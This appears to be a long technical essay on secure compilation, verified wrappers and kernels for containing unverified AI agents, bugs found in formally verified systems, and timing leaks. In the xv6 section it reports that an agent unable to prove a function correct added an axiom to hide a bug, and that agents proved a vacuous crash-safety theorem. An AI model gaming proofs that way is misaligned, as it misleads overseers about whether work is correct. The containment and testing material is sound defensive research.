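Suppose a component receives a secret digit and stores it in a private variable. In the source language, linked code cannot read the digit, so what that code publishes does not depend on the secret. At the lower level, the linked code ℓ reads the variable and publishes the digit. If the secret is 7, the trace contains the secret input 7 and the public output 7.

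That trace is possible in the source language too. Source-level code that always publishes 7, without reading anything, produces exactly the same trace when the secret happens to be 7. If the secret is 3, different source-level code that always publishes 3 reproduces the trace. For every trace, some source-level code can produce it by happening to publish the right value, so the compiler preserves all trace properties.

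Noninterference compares the two runs, with the same linked code in both. The lower-level code publishes 7 in one run and 3 in the other, so it breaks the rule. No one piece of source-level code could have done that without reading the secret. To preserve noninterference, it is enough for a compiler to meet this condition for every p and ℓ:

if t₁ and t₂ are both in T(ℓ[p↓]), then there is a single c with t₁ and t₂ both in T(c[p])

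Guessing no longer works, so the compiled system has to hide the component's data as well as protect it from changes. Abate and colleagues also show that the requirement gets stricter as the number of runs grows. For any number K, a compiler can preserve every safety hyperproperty whose violations can be shown with K runs, yet fail to preserve some that need K + 1.

The next stronger guarantee covers rules that relate different programs, such as "these two components always give the same output". Suppose two components each take a number from the linked code and return it unchanged, and differ only in some instructions that never run. In the source language, their outputs always agree. If lower-level code can read a component's instructions as data, however, it can supply 1 to the first component and 2 to the second, so the outputs differ. This ability is harmless for rules about a single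 component, because a source-level attacker could have a copy of that component's code written into it from the start. That argument fails for rules about two components, because the same attacker is linked with each of them and a built-in copy would not show which one is present. Preserving these rules therefore requires hiding each component's code from the code linked with it.

The order of the choices explains the whole hierarchy. The more information the source-level attacker may depend on, the easier it is to construct one:

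| What the compiler preserves against all linked code | What the choice of c may depend on | What the lower level must protect |
|---|---|---|
| Trace properties, including rule 1 | ℓ, the component and the trace | The component's integrity |
| Hyperproperties, including rule 2 | ℓ and the component | Also the secrecy of its data |
| Relations between programs | ℓ only | Also the secrecy of its code |

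At the top of the hierarchy is the preservation of all relations between programs, however many they involve:

for every ℓ there is a c such that, for every p, T(ℓ[p↓]) = T(c[p])

The equals sign also prevents the compiler from dropping any behaviour. For example, the compiler could not replace an arbitrary choice of which thread runs next with a fixed order. Rule 2, under which nothing the agent sends depends on a secret file, still holds when traces are removed, so ⊆ is enough for it.

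Whether the last two rows differ depends on the source language. In a language such as Lisp or Smalltalk, where programs can inspect one another's code, a compiler that preserves all hyperproperties also preserves relations between any finite number of programs. This is because the source-level attacker can check which component it is interacting with and adapt its behavior.

### The same back door in every program

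Full abstraction is among the most demanding guarantees in this hierarchy because it involves hiding differences between programs, but it does not imply the less demanding guarantees below it. The counterexample is very short, especially in the simplified form that Abate, Busi and Tsampas (2020) give in *Fully Abstract and Robust Compilation*.

Source programs are functions that take true or false and return a number. The target language has only numbers, so the compiler represents the two truth values as 0 and 1. The compiled function has to do something with other inputs, and this compiler makes it return 42:

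p↓(n) = p(n) if n is 0 or 1, and 42 otherwise

The compiler is fully abstract because it preserves both equivalence and difference between source functions. If two source functions agree on true and false, their compiled versions agree on 0 and 1, and both return 42 on every other input. If two source functions differ, their compiled versions differ on 0 or 1. The compiler is also correct, because compiled functions give the right answer on every input that a source program could supply. But the source function that always returns 0 satisfies the rule "never output 42" whatever code calls it, while lower-level code can pass 5 to the compiled version and get 42.

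If the compiled code read a file outside the workspace instead of outputting 42, the compiler would have installed a back door. Full abstraction allows this as long as every program gets the same back door, because it then doesn't help to tell programs apart. In a variant by Abate and colleagues, the compiled code reveals a secret input when it receives an unexpected argument, so noninterference fails as well.

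Patrignani and Garg know of no published fully abstract compiler that loses safety in this way. Still, people have confused what full abstraction proves with what they want it to guarantee. Abate and colleagues discuss a project that compiled a subset of the language ML to JavaScript. Its example of a goal was a policy that messages go only to correct web addresses and that certain secrets do not leak, which is close to rules 1 and 2. The project proved full abstraction, which on its own implies neither part of that policy.

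Abate, Busi and Tsampas prove that every fully abstract compiler has a translation of rules such that whenever a source component robustly satisfies a rule, the compiled component robustly satisfies the translated rule. But the translation may turn a strong rule into a trivial one. In their second example, the source and target programs are the same, but target-level linked code receives a signal whenever a private variable changes. A program that sets a private variable to 42 then reveals whether it was already 42, because no signal is sent if it was. The compiler is fully abstract because programs that are equivalent in the source change their private variables at the same moments, but it doesn't preserve noninterference. When source and target events are the same, a fully abstract compiler preserves a rule if and only if the translated rule is at least as strict as the original. However,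 working out the translation may not be feasible because it requires so much knowledge of the compiler.

The proposed criterion gives both kinds of guarantee and has two parts. First, running a compiled program must give the same result as running the source program and translating its behaviour. For languages without internal random or arbitrary choices, this implies full abstraction. Second, every kind of target-level linked code must have a source-level counterpart that observes the same things, up to the same translation of behaviour. Together, these imply that the compiler robustly preserves every hyperproperty in translated form. The translation no longer depends on the details of the compiler, so one can check that translated noninterference still means noninterference. In the example, the compiler meets the criterion once it puts each assignment in a small sandbox that hides the signal.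 The demonstration uses a toy language, so it shows that the two goals are compatible but not how much overhead a practical compiler would add.

### The price of hiding code

Much of what full abstraction protects has no bearing on security. Patrignani and Garg point out that when the target is assembly language, two equivalent components must compile to code of the same size, since linked code might otherwise measure the difference. A compiler would have to pad the shorter one, and might also have to clear registers and memory of anything that reveals how the code is laid out. Even with these measures, Abate and colleagues note, full abstraction is hopeless if linked code can measure time, whereas safety can still be preserved. Abadi's other main example, private communication channels implemented with encryption, had a similar problem. A later fully abstract version had to add meaningless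 messages to keep an observer of the network from learning from the traffic, which would use up bandwidth in practice.

Patrignani and Garg therefore aim only for safety. One of their compilers relies on capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that a program must present to use a protected memory location. For example, a component might keep an account balance and offer two functions, one that adds the absolute value of its argument to the balance and one that reports the balance. No source-level code can make the balance go down. In the compiled version, the balance is at address 0, which any attacker can name, but reading or writing there requires a capability that the component never gives away. The attacker can reach the balance only through the two functions, so it still cannot go down.

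This compiler adds no run-time checks because the target language enforces the capabilities. To prove that it robustly preserves safety, Patrignani and Garg construct, for each trace of an attack, source-level code that causes a corresponding trace. They also built two compilers that start from a typed source language in which well-typed components already satisfy the relevant safety rules robustly. The proof for the first of these doesn't need to construct source-level code. It relies on the invariant that every trusted location has a capability and no such capability ever reaches the attacker. Both languages in that proof are concurrent.

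This second method suits policy checks well because their developers already have a proof about the source code, and the compiler only has to preserve what was proved. However, these compilers still handle only small source languages and idealised target languages. Abate and colleagues wrote in 2018 that even safety would be hard to preserve efficiently for realistic languages without restrictions on the linked code.

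### A verified wrapper around an unverified agent

*Misquoted No More* (Andrici, Pribisova and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. Its framework, SEIO*, starts from F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. F* programs are normally translated into OCaml or C before they run, and Firefox and the Linux kernel contain cryptographic code produced this way. Neither the translation nor most of the surrounding code is verified.

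The running example is a wrapper for tasks whose results are easier to check than to produce. It receives the name of a file, a description of a task, and an agent. It reads the file, runs the agent, reads the file again, and passes both versions and the task description to a function called `validate`. If `validate` accepts the change, the wrapper reports success, and otherwise it reports failure. Andrici and colleagues prove the following for every file, task and agent:

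if the wrapper reports success, then validate(first contents, task, last contents) is true

Here "first" and "last" refer to what the wrapper read from the file during its run. This is a safety property. Even if the agent were incompetent or malicious, the wrapper would not report success for a result that `validate` rejects.

SEIO* compiles the wrapper to λ_io, a small typed language with functions, strings, numbers and four file operations (open, read, write and close). All λ_io programs terminate. A machine-checked proof shows that this compilation has the strongest property in the hierarchy of Abate and colleagues. The compiled wrapper therefore keeps its guarantee when it runs with any agent written in λ_io. It would also keep any other rule that the source wrapper satisfied against every source-level agent, including secrecy rules.

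A compiler needs a program's syntax, but within F*, an F* program exists as an ordinary function. As far as Andrici and colleagues know, nobody has verified the operation that converts such a function into syntax for any proof language. SEIO* avoids having to trust this operation. An unverified program produces a typing derivation, a step-by-step account of how the wrapper is built from smaller expressions, and F* checks that the derivation describes the original wrapper. If the check succeeds, a verified function turns the derivation into λ_io code. Only the first step, which is hard to prove correct in general, has to be checked for each translation.

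The security proof follows the formula at the top of the hierarchy. Given any agent ℓ in λ_io, it constructs a source-level agent c by following the types in ℓ. It then shows, one direction at a time, that the wrapper produces the same traces with c as the compiled wrapper does with ℓ. The direction from compiled to source behaviour is enough for any rule that still holds when traces are removed, such as rules 1 and 2.

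The wrapper does not enforce either of those rules. Between the two reads, the agent may open any file that the operating system lets it open, and the theorem does not limit this. If validation fails, the wrapper reports the failure but does not undo the agent's changes. A related framework, SCIO*, adds a reference monitor that controls the file operations of unverified code, and Andrici and colleagues hope to connect the two frameworks. The guarantee is also no stronger than the check in `validate`, which in their tests only checks whether the file's new contents equal the task description.

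"Any agent" also has a narrow meaning here. The agents in the tests were λ_io expressions, and λ_io has no operation for contacting a language model, using a network or starting another program. The theorem therefore does not cover Claude Code. Covering it would require adding such operations to the language and extending the proof to them.

λ_io is also not what the processor runs. To obtain an executable, an unverified step turns λ_io into another intermediate language, λ□. Tools from a project called Peregrine carry the result on to OCaml, where it is linked with OCaml code for the file operations. The security theorem ends before all of this. An agent that reaches the executable as machine code, or that brings a C library with it, could interfere with the wrapper in ways that no λ_io program can. The model also records what each read returns without describing the files themselves, so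 the operating system has to return the right contents.

These limits help explain how SEIO* could reach the strongest criterion. A typed λ_io agent cannot inspect the wrapper's memory or code, and it has no clock, so the target language already hides most of what would take a lot of work to hide in assembly. A weak guarantee that held down to machine code might protect a real agent system better than the strongest guarantee for compilation between two high-level languages. But proofs of the strongest kind can be chained, so the result remains useful if someone verifies the later compilation steps to the same standard.

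Such proofs are also becoming less work to write. The SEIO* proof has more than 900 top-level definitions, and Claude Opus 4.6 and later versions produced about 80 of them, usually by proving lemmas the researchers had stated. The longest of these proofs are over 200 lines.

### Sharing memory with unverified code

The wrapper and its agent exchange little more than strings, but many components share data structures with the code around them, which makes it much harder to determine what hostile code can change. If a component passes a library a reference (a pointer to memory that both can modify), the library can keep the reference for later use and follow it to any other memory it leads to. If the component then stores a new reference in the shared memory, the library also gains access to whatever that reference points to, without another call.

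*SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) handles this with labels. Every new reference starts as private, and the programmer can permanently mark it as shareable. F* checks that only shareable references reach unverified code, and that shareable memory never points to private memory. The verified program can then assume that a call to unverified code leaves all private memory unchanged. In the main example, a program grades a student's function for sorting a list. The student's code can change the list in any way, but it cannot alter the grade, which is private. Properties the list should have afterwards, such as being sorted and containing the same values, must be checked at run time.

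An agent framework could use the same division, with the policy and the list of allowed files in private memory and the text of the conversation in shareable memory. SecRef* satisfies the strongest criterion, as SEIO* does. However, it assumes that unverified code cannot invent references, which is true in a well-behaved high-level language but not in C. The proof again does not cover the final translation to OCaml.

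### What the two rules require

For rule 1, robust preservation of safety is enough. The lower level has to stop linked code from changing the policy check's data, jumping into the middle of the check, or opening files by itself. It does not have to hide anything, so the policy text and the check's compiled code can both be public.

Preserving rule 2 also requires hiding the component's data from linked code, even when the crude policy of refusing every `send` after a secret read enforces the rule. That policy is a safety property, but preserving it does not guarantee secrecy, because the argument that it implies rule 2 assumed that the agent learns a secret only through a read event. Suppose the policy check runs in the same process as a hostile library and has a password in its memory for its own use. The library can read the password directly without causing a read event. The policy then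 still allows the next `send`, so the password can leave the machine even though the compiled component obeys the policy.

Neither rule needs full abstraction or the secrecy of code. Abate and colleagues suggest judging a criterion by whether compiler developers would be willing to fix violations of it, and the history of Java and .NET suggests that they would not always fix violations of full abstraction. They would find it much harder to ignore a violation that let a library read stored passwords or files outside the workspace.

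An agent framework can also run the policy check in its own process instead of linking it with hostile code. Tools and libraries can then reach the check only by sending messages, and they cannot overwrite its data or read its passwords directly. Tool code still needs a sandbox so that it cannot open files without the check's approval. This design is somewhat slower because every call crosses between processes, but it works with ordinary compilers and with tools in any language. The kernel and the processor provide the separation that a secure compiler would otherwise have to build in, so the guarantee depends on whether they keep the processes apart.

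## Proofs carried down to the hardware, and failures in verified systems

seL4 is the best-known kernel with a machine-checked proof that it keeps processes apart. It is a microkernel, which means that it does little beyond running programs, dividing memory among them and passing their messages. File systems and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs.

### seL4 from specification to binary

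The seL4 proof starts from an abstract specification of what each kernel operation does. The kernel's developers proved that this specification enforces access rights and satisfies a form of noninterference, and that the kernel's C code refines the specification. In 2009 the proof ended at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler. Even a bug-free compiler could have broken the guarantee if its developers had interpreted the C standard differently from the people who wrote the proof.

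For some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the kernel's machine code refines its C code. This is the method of checking each translation instead of verifying the compiler. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker, as long as they build the kernel with the right settings. The same page lists what they do have to trust:

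| Assumption | What the developers assume | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct | A program keeps the kernel's privileges |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state | The kernel starts in a state that the proof excludes |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages the processor's temporary copies of data and memory maps correctly | A program reaches memory through an outdated map |
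| The kernel's own memory | The developers found every condition that keeps the kernel's view of memory normal | They missed a condition, and no proof failed as a result |
| Direct memory access | No device overwrites memory by itself | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts | A fault changes a stored permission |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes every way to learn a secret | A program learns a secret from timing |

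The last assumption matters only for secrecy, and the developers say they know it is false. Their proof covers where the kernel stores data but not timing, for which seL4 has separate protection mechanisms. The kernel cannot enforce the assumption about direct memory access on every machine, so whoever builds the system has to leave out devices with such access, restrict them with extra hardware, or verify their drivers. The developers also warn that some properties are proved only for certain platforms and configurations, so "runs on seL4" is too vague to describe a guarantee.

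seL4 argues that such a list is an advantage, because a user can examine a few specific assumptions instead of many thousands of lines of code. This is fair, but the list covers only the kernel. For the two-tool agent, the kernel can ensure that `read_file` reaches the disk only through a file server. Whether the server then opens `/work/notes.txt` or somebody's letters depends on the server's own code. Rule 1, under which the agent reads only files in the workspace, therefore needs a second proof on top of seL4's.

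### Joining one theorem to the next

Every proof about software assumes something about the machine that runs it. Two proofs join when the upper one assumes exactly what the lower one establishes. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) built an unusually complete chain of this kind in *Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*. Their system switches a lamp on and off when it receives certain network packets. They verified the program, its compiler and the design of the processor in a single proof assistant. The argument has three steps:

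1. If the source program runs as its language's definition requires, the system obeys its specification.
2. If the processor executes instructions as the instruction set's definition requires, the compiled program does only what the source program allows.
3. If the circuit behaves as its design describes, the processor executes instructions as that definition requires.

Leaving out the translations between vocabularies, this gives a chain of refinements:

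T(circuit) ⊆ T(machine code) ⊆ T(source program) ⊆ specification

The language definition and the instruction set each appear in two of the steps. A mistake in either cannot make the combined theorem false, because both neighbouring proofs use the same mistaken definition and neither definition appears in the final statement. For example, if the language definition wrongly allowed a number to grow without limit, nobody could prove that the compiler implements it. A reader therefore only has to understand the specification at the top and the description of the circuit at the bottom. This protection is lost if two teams use different definitions of the same layer.

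Below the circuit's design, the remaining assumptions are mostly about manufacturing and physics. Tools must turn the design into a working chip, and the electronics must behave as digital logic. The proof checker and the specification must also be trusted.

A later project, *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), replaced the lamp with a garage door that responds only to authenticated messages. Its theorem connects machine code and network packets to the mathematics of the cryptography. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) point out in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that both systems are small and run without an operating system. An agent that needs files and several processes cannot run on either.

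### A Unix-like kernel on a model of the processor

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a teaching kernel that has processes, files and pipes and runs on several processor cores at once. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 instructions for RISC-V, an open processor architecture. The proof is about the compiled bytes, so it does not rely on the compiler or linker being correct. It builds on the Sail model, an existing formal description of RISC-V, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended with shared memory, devices and power failures.

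Their theorem covers several of seL4's assumptions, including the boot code, the assembly code, address translation and direct memory access by the disk. It implies that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can respond only by printing "hello world" or one of a few specified error messages, however the cores, the devices and any power cuts interleave.

Another consequence of the theorem is more relevant to agents. If a user runs an unverified program in a sandbox that blocks system calls such as opening and deleting files, the program cannot modify any file except through files that were already open when it started. Moon and Varshney proved a similar limit for arbitrary tool calls, but this one applies to arbitrary code and extends down to a model of the processor. The program can still print anything, including a false prompt that looks like the system's own, so the theorem allows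 any screen output from when the program starts until the next restart.

The xv6 proof covers only safety properties. It does not show that the system ever responds, or that one process cannot learn another's secrets. seL4's proof covers secrecy but includes less of the hardware. Rule 2, under which nothing the agent sends depends on a secret file, would need a proof that covers both secrecy and the hardware included in the xv6 proof.

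The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus machine rental. Claude agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. Rocq checks these lines, so nobody has to read them all. But to know what the theorem about the screen means, a person has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and 21,212 lines of the processor model, and errors in either would matter.

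The agents also proved the wrong statement. One theorem was supposed to show that the file system survives a crash, but it assumed that every restart begins with a fresh disk, which made it vacuous, like the rule about an always-empty list in the PocketFlow test. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers had not read it in full and learned of the problem only when they asked whether all the projects were finished. In another case, an agent that could not prove a function correct added an axiom to hide a bug in it. A reviewer can catch this because Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on, but no comparable command detects a theorem that assumes too much.

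### Testing the bottom layer

Verifying a layer proves the assumptions made about it in the layer above, but no proof supports the lowest model. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested theirs by running 77 short programs on an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design. They checked whether the model allowed each result and found 35 discrepancies.

Many were harmless, but two meant that the first proofs, though correct, did not cover everything the emulated machine did. The model's disk carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk sometimes reordered them. The model also gave every core the same up-to-date view of memory, while a core in the emulator could briefly see old values. Kaashoek and Zeldovich extended the model to allow both behaviours and repaired the proofs.

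The proof work in turn exposed an error in the Sail model. After one core withdrew permission to use a piece of memory, another core could accidentally restore that permission while updating a status bit. The researchers had to correct this before they could complete the proof about memory maps, and Sail's developers agreed that it was an error. The work also exposed an error in the tool that translates the model into Lean.

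xv6 itself had 11 bugs, counting one in a user program. In one of them, the kernel loaded a new program into memory that had held another program's code, without telling the processor to discard its stored copies of the old instructions. The processor could then have run the old program's instructions in the new process. The emulator on which developers had always tested xv6 never behaves this way, but the real board keeps such copies. Testing on the emulator could not have revealed this bug, however many programs the developers ran.

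Verifying parts separately would have missed another bug. Two pieces of kernel code write to the same serial port, and each was proved correct on the assumption that no other code used the port. The researchers could not combine the two proofs into one theorem in Rocq because these assumptions conflicted. The conflict revealed a real race in which output could be lost.

### Bugs in verified distributed systems

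These cases come from people checking their own work. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that other researchers had verified. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data on several servers and have proofs that the copies remain consistent in a specified sense. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and the specifications, damaged and delayed network messages, simulated failures of the file system, and checked whether bugs in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

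| Where the bug was | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | It did not rule out carrying out a repeated request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code between the verified part and its surroundings | 0 | 8 | 3 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |

The search lasted more than eight months and turned up no bugs in the verified protocols. Unverified systems of the same kind have many such bugs, so the proofs clearly helped. But the faults outside the protocols could crash servers, return wrong data and invalidate the guarantees.

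Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the few hundred lines of code that translate between the verified program and the operating system. In Verdi, this code did not properly separate one client request from the next, so a client could insert an extra command. An agent framework has similar code that turns the language model's text into typed actions. Moon and Varshney's theorem applies only after that step, so it would still hold even if a similar bug made the framework carry out an action that the model had never properly requested.

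Fonseca and colleagues conclude that bugs cluster where verified and unverified components meet, rather than in the operating system or elsewhere in the trusted base. Their evidence about the trusted base is weaker, because they did not search the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware. The three systems were also research prototypes. Still, developers can use the study's findings to look for such faults. A testing tool that focuses on the specifications, the connecting code and the verification tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

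A formal specification of a design does not guarantee that the code implementing it is correct. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but the testing company Antithesis found bugs in implementations of it. The specification describes only the core of the protocol, so programmers had to write the rest according to their own understanding. Antithesis still considers the specification very useful, because it believes the programs would have had far more bugs without one.

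### Testing a verified compiler

Compilers are easier to test on a large scale because a program can generate the test cases. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues did this with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs whose meaning the language standard fully determines. As in Cedar's differential testing, they looked for programs that gave different results under different compilers. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers.

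In CompCert, the verified C compiler, Csmith found errors in the front end, the part that reads the source text, which had no proof at the time. It found none in the verified optimizations after about six years of processor time, although optimization errors were common in the other compilers. The researchers also found a gap in CompCert's model of one processor. The model did not limit the size of a number inside a certain instruction, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor cannot represent. The assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected it.

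Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) later examined the rest of what CompCert's users trust, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. Besides the language definitions, errors could enter through the way the compiler calls outside code. CompCert uses unverified helper programs for some difficult choices and then checks their outputs. The proof models each helper as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. A real program might not, so a proof that depended on equal outputs could fail in practice. Checking each output keeps such a helper from doing harm, provided that the proof relies only on the check.

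### Bugs beneath code that AI agents verified

AI agents now write both programs and proofs, which raises the question of whether their results fail in the same places. One of the first answers concerns lean-zip, a data compression library that ten agents wrote and verified in Lean. Among its main theorems is this one, for any data d smaller than about 1 GB:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break the library. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation so that the attacking Claude agent would not realize the code was verified and give up early. The agent ran the library on more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two bugs outside that code.

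One bug was in the code that reads archive file headers. It tried to reserve as much memory as a header stated, without checking the size, so a tiny file could crash the program. No theorem covered this code. The round-trip theorem could not have helped, because it applies only to data produced by `compress`, and an attacker can write a file by hand.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation could overflow and the runtime would reserve a very small block instead, so data could spill into neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this flaw, and developers had a fix under review when the account appeared. A monitor written in Lean, such as Tether's, has this runtime in its trusted base, so a runtime fault could change the monitor's data even though its theorems remained true.

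The lean-zip results follow the same pattern as those for CompCert and the distributed systems. Failing to find bugs in proved code doesn't show that the code never fails, and the proof is a better reason to believe that a particular error is absent. The searches do provide evidence about the assumptions behind the proofs. In each case, people found false assumptions within months, and for lean-zip a single agent needed one weekend.

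### How to read the proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project of this kind so far. With the verification company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs such libraries on generated inputs to look for crashes. Each test's entry point is a small program that passes the input to the library. Claude turned the tests into statements about every input, and Rocq checked the proofs.

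EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions. Let P be the compiled program for one entry point, and M the model of the machine and of Linux. The guarantee is then:

for every input x under 64 MB, P run on x in M exits without a crash, memory error or failed assertion

Each part of the statement sets a limit:

| Part of the guarantee | What falls outside |
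|---|---|
| 239 entry points | Functions in the same libraries that these tests do not call |
| A "single-threaded static binary" | Threads that interfere with each other, and code that a program loads while running |
| "any input under 64 MB" | Larger inputs |
| A fixed memory budget | Runs with a different amount of memory |
| Compiled code for RISC-V | Versions of the library for other processors |
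| A model of Linux | Any behaviour of the real kernel that differs from the model |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results, leaked secrets and forbidden file reads |

Suppose `read_file` uses one of these libraries to parse XML documents. The proof would show that no document under 64 MB could corrupt the program's memory, but only through the tested entry point and in the modelled environment. The tool probably runs in a program with several threads, on an Intel or AMD processor, and it may call the library in a different way. For the guarantee to cover the tool, its developers would have to match the proof's conditions or prove a new statement.

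Even a perfect match would not prove that rule 1 holds. An XML document can refer to another file, and a program that follows the reference may read outside the workspace without crashing or misusing memory. The proof rules out a hostile document breaking rule 1 by taking control of the tool, but the policy must still specify which references the tool may follow.

Within its limits, the guarantee is much stronger than passing a series of tests. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the work found hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. EconoTimes adds that Claude patched bugs during the work and that some targets have a specification but no proof. Users therefore have to check that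 a proof exists for the software they use and that it applies to their installed version, including any patch that version needed.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the architecture of most Intel and AMD processors. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but far more deployed systems use it. Like the other two projects of October 2026, this one works on the compiled program, so the source language does not matter.

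### Two readings of the record

Supporters of provable safety see the absence of bugs in the proved parts as a reason to prove more. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that powerful AI systems and the hardware beneath them should come with proofs that they meet human requirements. An AI could find these proofs without people having to trust it, because a simple checker would reject any mistakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) extends this to the physical world. It calls for a mathematical model of how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in the model.

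*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, suggests that if AI can automate proofs, security may stop being a race to repair the next flaw. The xv6 project and the proofs for 123 libraries support the premise that AI can automate proofs. Two researchers with AI agents verified xv6 in 102 days, while Anthropic puts the effort behind seL4's verification at 20 person-years. The conclusion about security requires more than automated proofs, as some supporters acknowledge. *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* promises reliability only if the specifications are correct and the hardware meets its own specifications.

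Critics focus on these conditions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, so a claim about the physical world is only as reliable as the model connecting the two. For many serious dangers, nobody has an accurate enough model. seL4's developers accept the general point and write that people must check the lowest-level assumptions about the physical world by other means.

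Supporters answer that a model can be cautious without being exact. It can allow for more behaviour than ever occurs, or bound the probability of harm. For example, the payment ledger in Ciliberto and colleagues reserves an extra 20 euros for each payment in case the provider exceeds its limit. Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to machines by including hardware faults in the model on which they prove programs correct. However, somebody still has to show that the provider never exceeds the limit by more than 20 euros, or that the model includes the faults that occur. The disk that reordered requests shows how easily a reasonable model can be too narrow.

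Murray and van Oorschot (2018) also warn that developers may change code to make it provable, and that users may have to give up devices or functions to satisfy a proof's assumptions. seL4's restrictions on devices are an example. xv6 needed few changes beyond its bug fixes, though the researchers removed a debugging function that ignored the kernel's locks. Murray and van Oorschot call this kind of assurance brittle because a single false assumption removes the proof's support for its conclusion.

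AI has weakened one part of this objection. A change to xv6 can move code around in the binary and so invalidate proofs that mention addresses. An agent repaired the proofs after each of 26 such updates, taking a median of 35 minutes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that people would hardly have been willing to do this after every compilation. But proof repair doesn't help when a new disk or processor violates an assumption, because no proof fails in that case, so someone has to test the new hardware against the model.

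Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but feels little confidence on hearing that a system has been "formally verified", because people mean so many different things by the term. Tolmach and Klaus make a similar distinction about AI-written proofs, which they say are very effective at finding bugs but do not yet settle whether a program is correct. They add that a formal model is useful before any proof is complete, since developers can test the real program against it.

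The strength of the critics' objection depends on the rule. A proof of rule 1 needs a model of files, processes, memory and a disk, and engineers can compare each of these with real machines and correct the model when it is wrong. The xv6 project did so within months. Preventing every kind of harm an agent could do would require a model of people and institutions, and there is no foreseeable way to check that model against reality in the same way. Rule 2 lies between the two. Its subject is as narrow as rule 1's, but a proof has to cover everything an observer could measure, and seL4's developers already know that their model leaves out time.

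## Leaks through timing and speculative execution

Suppose a program waits 1 second if a secret bit is 1 and 100 seconds if it is 0, then returns the same answer either way. Anyone who times the program can learn the bit. A model that records answers but not times gives both runs the same trace, so a proof of noninterference in that model can be correct while the secret leaks. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) uses a program like this to show that better processors cannot solve the whole problem, because the program itself causes the delay.

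One fix is to add whatever affects execution time to the model's traces. Processor makers publish too little about their designs for outsiders to calculate exact durations, so the traces usually include the things most likely to make the time vary instead.

### Constant-time code

Cryptographic libraries use this list to protect their keys. In "constant-time" code, a secret never determines which instructions run next or which memory address the program uses, and it is never an operand of an instruction whose duration depends on its operands. The code may still take longer for a longer message, because the length is public. Write leak(t) for the sequence of branch decisions, addresses and variable-time operands in a run t. The code is constant-time when:

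if pub(t₁) = pub(t₂), then leak(t₁) = leak(t₂)

This is rule 2, under which nothing the agent sends depends on a secret file, with leak(t) in place of the messages.

For example, a program may use a secret bit b to choose between two numbers, x and y. With an ordinary "if", b would determine which instructions run. A constant-time program instead computes b·x + (1 − b)·y, which uses both numbers whatever b is. Real libraries do this with bit operations. But an optimizing compiler can recognize that the formula makes a choice and replace it with a branch. The compiled program still gives the right answer for every input, so the compiler is correct in the usual sense, but leak(t) now contains b.

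Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for branches and memory accesses that depend on secrets in eight cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries for six processor architectures with many versions of the two most common compilers, GCC and LLVM, then ran each program with different keys and compared its branches and memory addresses. Of 5,716 binaries, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch, and 6.4% had at least one secret-dependent memory access. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code is formally proved free of these leaks. The problems were more common on less popular architectures and appeared at every optimization level.

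Schneider and colleagues did not assess how serious each case was, so the counts do not show how many keys an attacker could recover. They also had to separate the compiler's leaks from those already in the source, partly by maintaining a list of known problems by hand. However, comparing a few runs can miss leaks that occur only with unusual keys.

### Compilers that preserve it

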